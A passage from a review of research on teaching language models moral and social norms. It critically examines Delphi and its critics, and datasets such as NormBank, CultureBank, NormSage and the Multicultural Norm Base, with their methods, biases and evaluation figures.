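2. Delphi judges each version and part. A separate model infers likely consequences, such as someone's death, and these determine what Gert's rules imply.
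3. The system links every pair of judgments that contradict each other.
4. It chooses which judgments to keep, then takes a majority vote among them.

For the choice in step 4, the system maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that judgment's weight. The second sum runs over contradictory pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two judgments. Dropping a judgment therefore lowers the total by its weight and raises it by one point for each contradiction this resolves. Each rule has a weight of 1 and Delphi's crowd-trained verdict on the whole query has a weight of 3, so the system discards that verdict only if doing so resolves at least three contradictions. The method works in the genocide example, where the final answer is negative.

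Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest and is again measured against crowd opinion, because a majority vote of five workers determined the correct answer to each difficult query. The researchers stress that they chose Gert's rules to show that the method works and that other rules could be used instead.

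### The critique and the reply

Talat and colleagues object to building models like Delphi at all, not just to Delphi's mistakes, and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy." Their argument includes three separate claims.

Their first objection is that Delphi presents averaged opinions as ethical judgments. They cite a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. The ox's weight could be checked, but they argue that moral judgments can't be checked this way and that majorities have been badly wrong about morality. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe. They add that societies revise their moral views through debate, and nobody can debate a model's output. They also see a contradiction in the researchers' praise for the diversity of the data. Conflicting judgments are expected in a description of opinion,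 they argue, but a set of moral instructions shouldn't contradict itself.

*Can Machines Learn Morality* answers by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, saying that Delphi only describes what people believe. Conclusions about what people ought to do would need further arguments, which the paper says it doesn't offer. The paper also appeals to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns, a process called reflective equilibrium. On this view, conflicting judgments are a normal starting point for moral theory, even if the finished theory must be consistent.

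The reply answers the charge of contradiction, because inconsistent inputs don't make an inquiry incoherent. The researchers admit, though, that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way Rawls's method requires. The reply also shows that a model of moral opinion is possible in principle. It is less convincing as a defense of Delphi itself, because a survey reports what share of people gave each answer, while Delphi returned "it's wrong." The researchers also used terms that don't fit a survey, calling the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and describing Delphi as having a "moral sense."

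Their later wording comes closer to meeting the objection. According to Talat and colleagues, the 2021 preprint described the judgments as diverse, gathered "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background," and called applying ethical theories to complex real-life situations "arbitrary and simplistic." By 2022 the team included a philosopher, Regina Rini, and the framework was based on Rawls's work. The 2025 article describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, mainly educated white crowd workers. Other researchers can check that claim because it specifies a group, though Delphi's verdicts still don't mention the group.

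Second, Talat and colleagues argue that a verdict on a snippet of text is ill-defined, because a phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't say who is acting or in what circumstances. They cite an experiment in which people made different choices when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. They also object that Delphi mixes different kinds of judgment. It returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which breaks a religious rule.

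The researchers' best evidence against this is the test with 259 situations, where Delphi's verdicts usually changed with the details as people's did. But those situations already included the relevant details. Delphi's format had no option for requesting a missing fact or answering "it depends", and the "discretionary" class covers harmless choices, not unclear questions. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixing of judgments by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That is a fair reason to include etiquette, but not to include judgments like the one about soy milk.

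Talat and colleagues' third claim is that nobody is accountable for the model's verdicts. They argue that the crowd workers can't know or control what the model does with their answers, and that the model can't take responsibility because it isn't an agent. If engineers build such a model into a larger system, the people it affects may not see its judgments and so couldn't contest them.

The researchers agree that Delphi should not be a moral authority or a source of advice, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. They have also released the code and, on request, the data. Their position addresses who should make moral decisions, but not who is responsible when Delphi's verdicts have consequences. In one application, Delphi scored five candidate sentences at each step of a computer-generated story, and the system kept one with a high score. Workers rated the resulting stories as more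 caring and fair, but a reader would not know that other sentences had been rejected based on Delphi's scores. This hardly matters for stories, but the researchers also adapted Delphi to detect hate speech, where a hidden verdict could get someone's post removed. Delphi-Hybrid helps a little, because a person can trace which rule or judgment produced an answer.

The journal version cites the critique only once, for the view that morality is too individual and personal to build into machines, and responds with evidence that people's moral systems have much in common. This does not address the argument by Talat and colleagues, which is that ethics is social and that people work it out together through dissent.

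### From matching verdicts to examining them

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022) examined which moral principles, if any, Delphi had picked up, since high agreement with crowd workers does not show this. The researchers gave Delphi standardized questionnaires from moral psychology and compared its answers with known patterns among human groups. Despite some inconsistencies, Delphi tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups that had supplied its annotations. This supports the Delphi researchers' claim that the model describes opinion, as long as that means its annotators' opinion and not that of people in general. The result is somewhat fragile, because a model whose verdict on drumming changes between 12:15 and 12:30 may answer a reworded questionnaire differently.

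In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues ask, as an open question, whether a model could return several conflicting judgments with a degree of confidence in each. They also point to work on "pluralistic" alignment, which tries to represent more than one set of values in a model. They took a small step in that direction in their own tests. For the difficult queries from the demo, they reported accuracy separately for cases on which all five workers agreed and cases on which they didn't. In the second group, a model that sided with two of the five workers was still counted as wrong.

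## NormBank: norms that change with the situation

People who disagree about whether it's rude to yell may be picturing different places. Delphi returned a negative judgment of yelling when a query gave no context, but few people mind it on a roller coaster. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by recording the conditions under which each of its about 155,000 norms holds. The dataset is separate from Delphi's Commonsense Norm Bank.

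### Conclusions that a new fact can cancel

Ziems and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cup of hot coffee. A customer in a cafe can drink it. If the person turns out to be a barista at work, drinking it breaks a norm, even though the first description is still true. A schoolchild who drinks coffee in a classroom also breaks a norm.

Norms like this are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but give way to certain further facts. Reasoning with them is non-monotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, which is monotonic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion:

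if A ⊢ C, then A, B ⊢ C

The symbol ⊢ means that C follows from whatever is to its left. Let A be "someone is drinking coffee in a cafe," B "this person is the barista on duty" and C "this is acceptable." C is a reasonable conclusion from A alone but not from A and B together, so the rule fails.

A further fact can also restore a conclusion that an earlier fact overturned. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* gives the example of a red object that later looks blue. It seems to have changed color, until the observer remembers wearing blue-tinted glasses and goes back to thinking it's red. Similarly, a barista on a break can presumably drink the coffee after all.

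The conditions also have to be judged together. For example, it's typically okay to drink soda while working, and typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, but it's not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

Others had already applied this idea to norms. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) describes a 2020 dataset in which crowd workers wrote facts that would strengthen or weaken rules from Social Chemistry 101. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a model trained to generate questions about the missing fact most likely to change a verdict. NormBank instead stores contrasting contexts for the same behavior, so that a model can learn which facts change the verdict.

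### The SCENE scheme

Ziems and colleagues sorted conditions into the SCENE scheme (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette) to keep the number of possible contexts manageable. The scheme follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared people in everyday life to actors performing for an audience.

| Element | Examples | Initial source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
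| Setting | Cafe, bus, hospital | A general knowledge base and labels on film clips | 129 |
| Environment | Country, holiday, noise, weather, formality | Research on how norms form | 404 constraints |
| Roles | Barista, customer, patient | GPT-3 | 928 |
| Attributes | Age, religion, diet, being dizzy | Research literature | 578 constraints |
| Behaviors | Drinking coffee, spitting | GPT-3, then filtering | About 113 per setting |

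Forbes and colleagues had shown workers a situation and asked for the norms. Ziems and colleagues reversed this, giving workers a setting and a behavior and asking them to describe contexts in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. This pushed workers to think beyond the obvious case. For example, a correct answer on the qualifying test was that carrying a gun on an airplane can be "expected," presumably of an air marshal.

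Workers built each context from constraints, mostly chosen from menus, such as "temperature is freezing." They joined constraints with AND and listed alternatives with OR. Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected if

(role is dentist) OR (role is patient AND behavior is checking in)

which leaves patients in the chair free to spit. The logic is easy to get wrong, so Ziems and colleagues tested it with a question about eating shrimp in a restaurant. A worker who wants to say that this is unexpected of Jews, Hindus, vegans and vegetarians must not join the four with AND, because the norm would then cover only someone who was all four at once.

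The finished dataset has 155,423 norms and 408,407 constraints, or about 2.6 per norm. Workers found 69% of the values they needed in the menus and typed in the rest. They earned a median of $30 an hour, including a bonus for each extra constraint. The bonus encouraged detail, but it may also have led workers to add unnecessary constraints.

The menus also limit what NormBank covers. *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) points out that NormBank's norms come from a list of high-level scenarios rather than real conversations. GPT-3 proposed the behaviors, so a practice that neither the model nor the workers produced is missing.

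### Improper or merely improbable

The three labels merge norms about what people should do with norms about what they usually do, which Cialdini and colleagues had separated. "Expected" covers behavior that is obligatory or very likely, "okay" covers behavior that is permitted or moderately likely, and "unexpected" covers behavior that is taboo or very rare.

Two NormBank entries share the label "unexpected". One describes a barista talking about sex in a cafe, and the other describes growing tomatoes in a garden in freezing weather without a greenhouse. A model trained on these labels gets the same target for both, although the barista would offend people and the gardener would only lose the tomatoes.

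Littering is even harder to label. Cleanliness is one of NormBank's environmental constraints, and Cialdini and colleagues had found that littering was common in a dirty garage despite general disapproval. Under NormBank's definitions, a worker thinking about disapproval would label that behavior "unexpected", while one thinking about frequency would label it "okay". *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) had avoided this problem by storing a behavior's evaluation and prevalence in separate slots, alongside the conditions. NormBank could have combined its constraints with separate labels for evaluation and prevalence.

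### How many of the norms are right

Ziems and colleagues asked outside evaluators to rate a sample of norms instead of reporting agreement between annotators, because the task was creative and two workers could give different correct contexts. The evaluators also rated norms whose constraints a language model had written from the setting, behavior and label.

| Measure | Workers | BART | GPT-3 |
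|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints can be true together | 82.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| The label is correct in that context | 55.0% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Constraints are relevant and not redundant | 81.7% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| Constraints help express a human expectation | 72.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Average number of constraints | 2.68 | 1.62 | 2.34 |

By majority vote, the evaluators marked only about half of the workers' own norms as fully correct. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a majority can agree on NormBank's norms, unlike on moral dilemmas, because the norms are observable.

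Some of the rejected norms may be right. An annotator who probably knew the Cambodian tradition of Pithi Srang Preah labeled honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year. Another, unfamiliar with the tradition, marked it as unexpected. They disagreed because one knew more about Cambodia, not because they held opposing views about ancestors. The better-informed annotator could easily be outvoted if most of the others don't know the practice.

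The figures for GPT-3 suggest the same problem. Evaluators accepted its norms more often than the workers', and Ziems and colleagues think this is because GPT-3 wrote more conventional ones. They had asked the workers for unusual contexts, so a lower score for the workers' norms was to be expected. But the 55% doesn't separate the other norms into those that are unusual and those that are wrong.

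### Experiments with the models of the time

Besides having models write constraints, Ziems and colleagues tested whether small language models could predict the label for settings and behaviors that had not appeared together in training. The best model, RoBERTa, matched the workers' label 75.4% of the time. It had therefore learned regularities in how workers use the labels, but its score isn't evidence that the labels are accurate, and evaluators rejected many of them.

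BART, trained on NormBank, produced no contradictions in the sample, but it generated one fewer constraint per norm than the workers wrote. GPT-3 was given only seven examples and sometimes generated odd conditions. For example, it labeled drinking milk on an athletic field unexpected for anyone who isn't the coach and isn't hydrating in warm weather. BART labeled it unexpected for athletes who are playing sports.

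The researchers also trained RoBERTa on NormBank before training it on four other tasks. Two come from Scruples, one of the collections behind Delphi, and require moral judgments about real-life anecdotes or pairs of actions. Social IQa tests reasoning about people's motives and reactions, and CosmosQA tests reasoning about cause and effect in everyday situations. For comparison, they also used Social IQa and CosmosQA as preparatory training.

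| Accuracy on (%) | No preparation | CosmosQA first | Social IQa first | NormBank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Scruples, pairs | 64.3 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 64.1 | – | 64.2 |
| CosmosQA | 59.8 | – | 63.5 | 61.2 |

First training models on NormBank raised all four scores, but only the gains on the two Scruples tasks were statistically significant. The larger gain, 6.8 points on pairs of actions, had little to do with situational norms specifically, because training on Social IQa produced almost the same gain. The tasks are also a slightly awkward choice for a dataset that Ziems and colleagues describe as purely descriptive. They require users to sign an agreement acknowledging that it is not a source of advice.

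None of these tests introduces the decisive fact partway through a conversation. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) did this with nine models, including GPT-5.1, and used invented words so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Nearly all the models accepted facts that supported their current answer more readily than facts that undermined it. Several correctly labeled a new fact as weakening the conclusion but didn't change their answer. So a model can correctly label a condition as relevant and still not apply it, though the models tested are no longer the strongest.

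### Country as a constraint

All the annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, although SCENE's menu of countries began with all 195 United Nations member and observer states and its holidays include Holi and Lunar New Year. A norm with the constraint "country is Cambodia" therefore records what someone in the United States believes about Cambodia. That person may well have lived in Cambodia, as the annotator who knew about Pithi Srang Preah perhaps had, but the constraint doesn't show where the belief came from.

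The shrimp question shows how such beliefs can enter the data. Workers were told to assume that Hinduism disallows shellfish, but many Hindus eat shrimp, especially in coastal regions such as Bengal. A worker who passed the test had learned to write constraints correctly, but also a generalization that many Hindus would reject.

Only 24% of NormBank's norms mention any aspect of culture, counting country, religion, race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, sexuality and social class. The rest have no stated limit on where they apply, although Americans wrote them too.

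How much this matters depends on how far everyday norms differ between societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library or eating at a funeral. The order from most to least appropriate was similar everywhere, and the differences between societies were relatively small. This supports NormBank's emphasis on the situation. However, the participants were mostly young and many were students, and the survey used behaviors that people recognize almost anywhere, which excludes culturally specific practices such as Pithi Srang Preah.

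### What more context can settle

Adding context works best when people disagree because they have imagined different situations. Once they know whether the coffee drinker is a customer or the barista, most of them will probably agree. The 90-society survey gives some idea of when added context stops helping. Participants chose the main objection that someone might have to each behavior. How often they chose "lacks sense" depended mostly on the situation, and the behavior itself accounted for only 21% of the variation. For "vulgar," the behavior accounted for 91%. Someone who finds a behavior vulgar in one place is likely to find it vulgar in another, so more detail about the place probably won't change their judgment.

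The context in the Cambodian example was complete, with the people, the behavior and the holiday all given, but the second annotator was still wrong. Correcting a mistake like that requires annotators who know the practice.

When people know the practice and still disagree, a constraint can record the disagreement without resolving it. One NormBank entry permits smoking a cigar in a limousine if the smoker is an adult, the limousine's rules allow it, and the other passenger is neither a young child nor bothered by smoke. These conditions are sensible, but they make the norm depend on the other passenger's preference. If that passenger is bothered, the entry no longer applies and offers no compromise. A later dataset, PACT, covers how residents of one country can disagree even about a fully described case.

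Norms can conflict even when the whole situation is visible. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a project that included two of NormBank's creators, contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on first-person videos. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Cooperation favors stepping in to help, while safety favors keeping away. The correct answer is to get to dry ground first. Two people checked each question, and the researchers settled disagreements. Humans then scored 92% and the best model of the time 54%, though the human score partly reflects this checking procedure, which was designed to produce high agreement. On a sample of questions, better models made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes came from giving priority to the wrong norm.

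Norms also change over time. In 22 societies with comparable data from 20 years earlier, the survey found that crying had become more acceptable in all of them and flirting less acceptable in most. Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly NormBank will go out of date. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that norms vary too much and shift too fast for a model to rely on stored knowledge, so it has to work them out from how a group treats people who break them.

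Models are not yet good at following norms that change with the situation. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests models in interactive tasks with unstated norms, Claude Opus 5 completed the task and respected the norm in at most 55% of cases, compared with 88% for humans. A language model given the norm in advance succeeded in about 90%. An accurate record of the local norm, written by someone who knows the place, would therefore still help a great deal.

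## CultureBank and other norms extracted from online text

People describe local norms online without a researcher asking them to. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn TikTok and Reddit comments into *CultureBank*, a collection of about 23,000 short records, called cultural descriptors, of what particular groups of people do. They wanted to capture everyday practices that Wikipedia misses and to record how far people disagree about them. Later model-training projects have used CultureBank as a test.

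### From comments to descriptors

For the TikTok half, Shi and colleagues collected 34,000 posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock, and 720,000 English comments, from May 2019 to August 2023. They processed the comments in five steps:

1. **Filtering.** A small classifier, trained on 280 hand-labeled comments, kept about 400,000 comments as relevant to culture. In a test, 69% of the comments it kept were relevant.
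2. **Extraction.** Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, filled in a form for each comment: who does what, to whom, where and why. Its answers were 82% accurate in a test.
3. **Clustering.** Software grouped similar records, first by cultural group and then by content. The researchers dropped clusters with fewer than five comments, which left about 13,000.
4. **Summarizing.** Mixtral, another open model, reduced each cluster to one record. The researchers had trained it for this on 1,000 summaries by GPT-4.
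5. **Moderation.** The researchers removed toxic, discriminatory and very personal content with the help of software, leaving 11,754 descriptors.

The Reddit half began with 7 million comments that matched cultural keywords. A classifier kept 2.6 million, and the researchers processed a random 528,000 of them to reduce computing costs, which produced 11,236 descriptors. The forums that supplied the most relevant comments included AskAnAmerican, france, AskEurope and thenetherlands, so this half is probably skewed toward the United States and Western Europe.

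Many descriptors are not norms. One records that Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, Swahili and English, and another that Americans use "chickpeas" and "garbanzo beans" interchangeably. Only 13% of the TikTok descriptors and 6% of the Reddit ones fall under "social norms and etiquette", although some norms appear under other topics, such as food.

Four researchers checked 200 of the finished TikTok descriptors. They found 98.5% well formed, 84.5% meaningful and 93.3% "traceable", meaning that an internet search turned up enough related information. They rated traceability rather than accuracy because they often didn't belong to the group described. Popular stereotypes are also easy to find online, so this check can't distinguish them from accurate reports.

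### What the agreement value measures

One TikTok entry is about tipping in Australia. The full form also has fields for the goal, the recipient, the recipient's behavior, the relation between the two people, and the topic.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cultural group | Australian |
| Context | In Australia, particularly in restaurants and bars |
| Actor | Customers |
| Actor's behavior | Tipping is not common or expected, due to fair wages and good service |
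| Other description | Some high-end establishments are an exception |
| Agreement | 0.5 |

The agreement value is the average of a score that the extraction model gave each comment in the cluster, rounded to one decimal place:

agreement = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n, with n ≥ 5

Each a is 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues describe 1 as meaning that the comment agrees with the extracted information, but their instructions to the model define it as 1 if the comment treats the behavior as a norm and 0 if it treats it as a taboo. The two definitions can give opposite scores. For example, "Nobody tips here" would score 1 under the first definition because it agrees with the statement that Australians don't tip, but it could score 0 under the second because it treats tipping as something people don't do.

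To keep the scores consistent, the researchers included an optional step that turned "Japanese do not give tips" into "Japanese give tips" and flipped the score. The summarizing model then reworded each cluster, with instructions to keep only the dominant opinion when comments conflicted. The Australian summary was worded in the negative. Its score of 0.5 could mean that commenters were evenly split, or that some scores were for tipping and others for not tipping.

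Low values are also a problem, because a behavior that every comment treats as taboo gets a value of 0 even though the commenters agree completely. Real division produces values near 0.5. But when the researchers converted the entries into prose, they told GPT-3.5 to describe behaviors with low values in phrases such as "unusual" or "highly controversial". The resulting text about Japan is less useful to a traveler than "people in Japan don't tip". It describes attempting to tip as customary for customers, considered rude or unnecessary in Japanese culture, and highly controversial.

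Even a correctly computed value describes comments, not a population. Suppose that one Australian in ten tips, and that tippers are five times as likely as other Australians to comment on a video about tipping. If everyone who comments does so once, the tippers' share of the comments is

(5 × 0.1) / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

The commenters don't have to be Australian either. In the example Shi and colleagues use to explain their method, a visitor to Japan left a tip and the owner returned it. The agreement value therefore isn't a response distribution like a survey's, because nobody knows who could have answered and didn't.

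### Testing and training models on CultureBank

Shi and colleagues first tested models with yes/no questions about whether most people in a group would agree with a behavior. They counted "yes" as correct if the agreement value was above 0.5. For an entry like the Australian one, the correct answer would be "no", meaning that most Australians do not agree that tipping is uncommon. GPT-3.5 scored 65.4 and GPT-4 scored 58.9 on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. The researchers attribute GPT-4's lower score partly to its caution in ambiguous cases.

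The main test is closer to ordinary use. One model turned each descriptor into a question from an imagined client, such as a traveler asking how to say thank you in a Japanese restaurant. Another model answered, and GPT-4 judged whether the descriptor followed from the answer. The entailment score is the probability that GPT-4 assigned to "yes", as a percentage. The best models without extra training scored about 67, and most models did worse on descriptors based on fewer comments.

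The researchers then trained models in two stages, first on 9,402 TikTok descriptors and then on 2,000 practice questions with answers written by a model that could see the relevant descriptor. One version learned to imitate these answers, while another learned by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The table shows the results for Mixtral on CultureBank's test and two others. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's answers with survey responses from different countries. CultureNLI tests whether a model judges the relation between two sentences as American or Indian annotators do.

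| Model | CultureBank test | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, United States | CultureNLI, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 66.9 | 79.5 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Mixtral, trained by imitation | 67.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Mixtral, trained on preferences | 68.7 | 80.5 | 56.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | – | 80.0 | 72.0 |

The gains are small, and the version that improved most on CultureBank got worse at CultureNLI. Two of the researchers compared the preference-trained model's answers with the original's, and judged the preference-trained model more culturally aware 44% of the time and the two models tied 38% of the time. The researchers found these choices difficult, partly because they didn't belong to the groups concerned.

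They also noticed that the trained models gave shorter and more specific answers than GPT-4, which tended to produce generic lists. Specific answers can still be wrong or irrelevant. When a backpacker asked about European dairy products, a trained model suggested artisanal cheese shops in France but also Prosciutto di Parma, a ham.

The instructions for the practice answers told the model to use the cultural insight without stating its source. The descriptors included a group and an agreement value, but this training taught models to present claims from TikTok as their own expertise.

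### Comparing Chinese and American norms

CultureBank puts the norms of many groups into one format but doesn't compare them in the same situation. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for China and the United States. The American norms come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of crowd-written rules of thumb, and the Chinese norms come from Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site.

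The researchers translated the American situations into Chinese, searched Zhihu for each one and collected the top-voted answers to 508,681 questions. A multilingual model then matched situations to questions by meaning, producing 3,069 matches. In a sample of 100 matches, about 80% were correct. GPT-3 then extracted rules of thumb from the answers, chose the Chinese rule most relevant to each American one and labeled how the two were related.

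One matched situation is telling a teacher that a classmate cheated on a test. The American norm is "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale", while the Chinese norm is that it's not wrong to report a cheating student. The label is "contradiction", because only the American norm disapproves of telling. "Entailment" here means only that two norms express similar attitudes, which is looser than its usual meaning that one sentence follows from another.

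Three annotators who had each lived in both cultures for at least ten years checked the pairs. They corrected the relation label in 38.1% of cases, so GPT-3's labels alone would have made a poor dataset. In the final version, 35% of pairs agree, 14% contradict each other and 51% are unrelated.

Some of the contradictions may not be differences between China and the United States. The rule about tattling may come from a single American worker, and plenty of Americans would support reporting a cheat. In the worked example that the researchers gave GPT-3, the American norm is to attend a friend's wedding, and the Chinese norm is that your friend will understand if you can't. They labeled this a contradiction, but the same person could easily believe both. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may reflect disagreement within each culture, since they used only the top-voted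 answer to each question.

The two sources also differ in social class. More than 80% of Zhihu's users are middle class, compared with 47% of the Social Chemistry 101 workers. Zhihu also censors some content. CH-Wang and colleagues say their norms are descriptive in Cialdini's sense, meaning that they describe what people do, but the rules they collected mostly express approval or disapproval.

The researchers found that contradictions were somewhat more common in situations involving separation, divorce and lost family ties, which fits earlier research on the importance of close relationships in Chinese society. But the correlations were very weak (0.06 to 0.07). They attribute this to the size of the dataset, but a small dataset makes estimates less certain without systematically lowering them.

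The pairs also test whether a model can label the relation between two norms and explain its answer. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 54.5 out of 100 after training on about 2,000 of these pairs, compared with 33.5 for the same kind of model trained on about 549,000 general entailment examples. Supplying the dataset's own explanations raised accuracy from 53.4% to 96.1%, which isn't surprising because an explanation such as "Both norms express disapproval" nearly states the label.

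### Norms from conversations, and from no text at all

In *NormSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) looked for norms in conversations, where people may follow or break norms without mentioning them. Their material includes American and British television series, a documentary, negotiations, and Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. They split it into passages of five lines and asked GPT-3 what norms each passage involved.

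GPT-3 then checked its own output in two ways. It judged whether the norm was relevant to the conversation, and it answered the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" The researchers calculated its confidence as

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and discarded norms that scored below 0.7. After they removed duplicates, more than 20,000 norms remained, of which 1,250 refer to a specific culture. The wording of the question is unfortunate, because a model might answer "no" to a harsh but real custom.

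Crowd workers rated the correctness of norms from the best version of the system at 4.6 out of 5 on average. For norms about particular cultures, the researchers picked contradictory pairs, hid the culture names and asked people familiar with both cultures to match each norm to its culture. They were right 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This test also rewards stereotypes, because they're easy to assign to a culture whether or not they're accurate. One of the norms is that it's not uncommon for Pakistani brides and grooms to first meet on their wedding day. It came from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family, and sitcoms often exaggerate cultural differences for laughs.

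In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT only descriptions of imaginary conversations and asked what norms would apply. The descriptions used ten social factors, including culture, topic, place, and the speakers' ages and relative power. A filter removed implausible combinations, such as a student and a professor chatting about daily life in a police station. ChatGPT then checked the norms it had written. The dataset contains 155,929 norm statements for American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan cultures.

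Raters native to each culture scored 200 statements per culture. Average correctness was between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 for five of the cultures, but only 3.16 for British norms. The paper reports one rater per culture in one place and five per norm in another, so the low British score might reflect one strict rater. Pham and colleagues also found that many norms were too general because ChatGPT had ignored some of the social factors.

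Training on these statements raised the score of Llama 3, a small open model, from 72.5 to 81.0 on EtiCor, a test of etiquette in five world regions. The score rose by 9.7 points for India and by 8.4 for Latin America, although none of the six cultures is Latin American. Much of the gain therefore probably came from general ideas about politeness or practice with the kind of answer the test requires, not from knowledge of particular cultures.

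Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write the conversations in *NORMDIAL*. They started from 50 Chinese norms written by experts, had ChatGPT add more Chinese norms and American counterparts, and asked native speakers to correct them. ChatGPT then wrote 4,231 dialogues in Chinese and English in which someone follows or breaks a norm. It was less reliable at labeling individual turns. Only about half of the turns it marked as violations were violations, and many of the others merely led up to one.

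### When a model's statements become the target

The Multicultural Norm Base consists of statements ChatGPT generated when asked about six cultures. If ChatGPT describes Afghan greetings incorrectly, the error enters the dataset as a norm. Another model trained on the dataset learns the error, and a test built from the same statements counts it as correct. No step requires input from anyone in Afghanistan, so the score measures agreement with ChatGPT.

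Having the model check its own work removes fewer errors than it might seem to. Let f be the share of generated statements that are false, m the share of false statements that pass the check, and t the share of true statements that pass. The share of false statements left in the dataset is

fm / (fm + (1 − f)t)

Suppose that 20% of the statements are false and that a check passes 90% of the true ones. If the check is independent and passes 30% of the false ones, about 8% of the statements that pass are false. If the model used for the check reproduces the misconceptions behind the false statements and passes 80% of them, the share is about 18%.

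Fung and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. They compared GPT-3's check with one by T0pp, a model one-sixteenth its size, on 100 norms that people had labeled correct or incorrect. The two were about equally accurate, at 81% and 82%, but T0pp ranked the correct norm above the incorrect one in 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for GPT-3. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept norms because it had written them. The sample is small, but using a different model for the check is an easy precaution.

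CultureBank is less exposed because its descriptors start from people's comments. But GPT-4 wrote the examples used to train the summarizing and question-writing models, then judged the answers. Models that write like GPT-4 might have an advantage on this test.

The projects also differ in how much of their output people checked.

| Project | Source of the norms | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| CultureBank | Comments, which models extracted and summarized | Samples from several steps, including 200 finished descriptors from each platform |
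| Zhihu comparison | Top-voted answers, which GPT-3 turned into rules | All 3,069 pairs, by people who had lived in both cultures |
| NormSage | GPT-3's interpretation of conversations | Ratings and labels for samples of about 100 |
| Multicultural Norm Base | ChatGPT's answers about imaginary situations | 1,200 statements, less than 1% of the total |
| NormDial | 50 expert norms, which ChatGPT expanded | All the norms, and samples of the dialogues |

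Checking a sample shows roughly how many errors a dataset contains but leaves most of them in place. In the Zhihu comparison, annotators checked all the labels and corrected more than a third. Neither kind of check can find norms that ChatGPT never produced, because reviewers only see the statements it did produce.

### Reach and blind spots

Mining online text lets a dataset cover groups that researchers would rarely recruit. CultureBank lists 730 cultural groups in its TikTok half and 1,850 in its Reddit half, including Californians and Italian Americans as well as nationalities. It also includes customs that an annotator abroad might not think of, such as Norwegian families saving candy for Saturdays. Some of CultureBank's commenters are describing their own lives, whereas NormBank's American annotators had to rely on what they knew about other countries.

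The diversity of views is harder to recover. The summarizing model kept only the dominant opinion, so a minority view generally shows up only in the agreement value. The moderators also removed very subjective opinions, including negative ones. This removes insults, but people also express many norms through disapproval.

The descriptors don't record whether the comments came from members of the group or from visitors. A visitor's story can be good evidence. The visitor to Japan whose tip was returned learned something about how people there respond to tipping. But visitors can also generalize from one restaurant to a whole country, and they may not know the reason for what they saw. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective a description reflects.

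Complaints can be misleading in a similar way. In one descriptor, South Africans express frustration at having to calculate prices and taxes. Its agreement value is 0.1. Shops in South Africa normally include tax in their prices, so the comments were probably about shopping somewhere else, such as the United States. The entry gives only "when paying for items" as the context.

The largest gap is probably in norms that nobody finds worth mentioning. People use the hashtag #cultureshock for things that surprised them, so Shi and colleagues expect the data to exaggerate differences and underrepresent ordinary or widely shared behavior. A model trained only on such comments about a country might be able to describe the customs that foreigners find strangest, but not how people there greet a neighbor. CH-Wang and colleagues expect a similar gap on Zhihu, where people have little reason to ask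 about situations that everyone knows how to handle.

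## NormAd: judging etiquette in 75 countries

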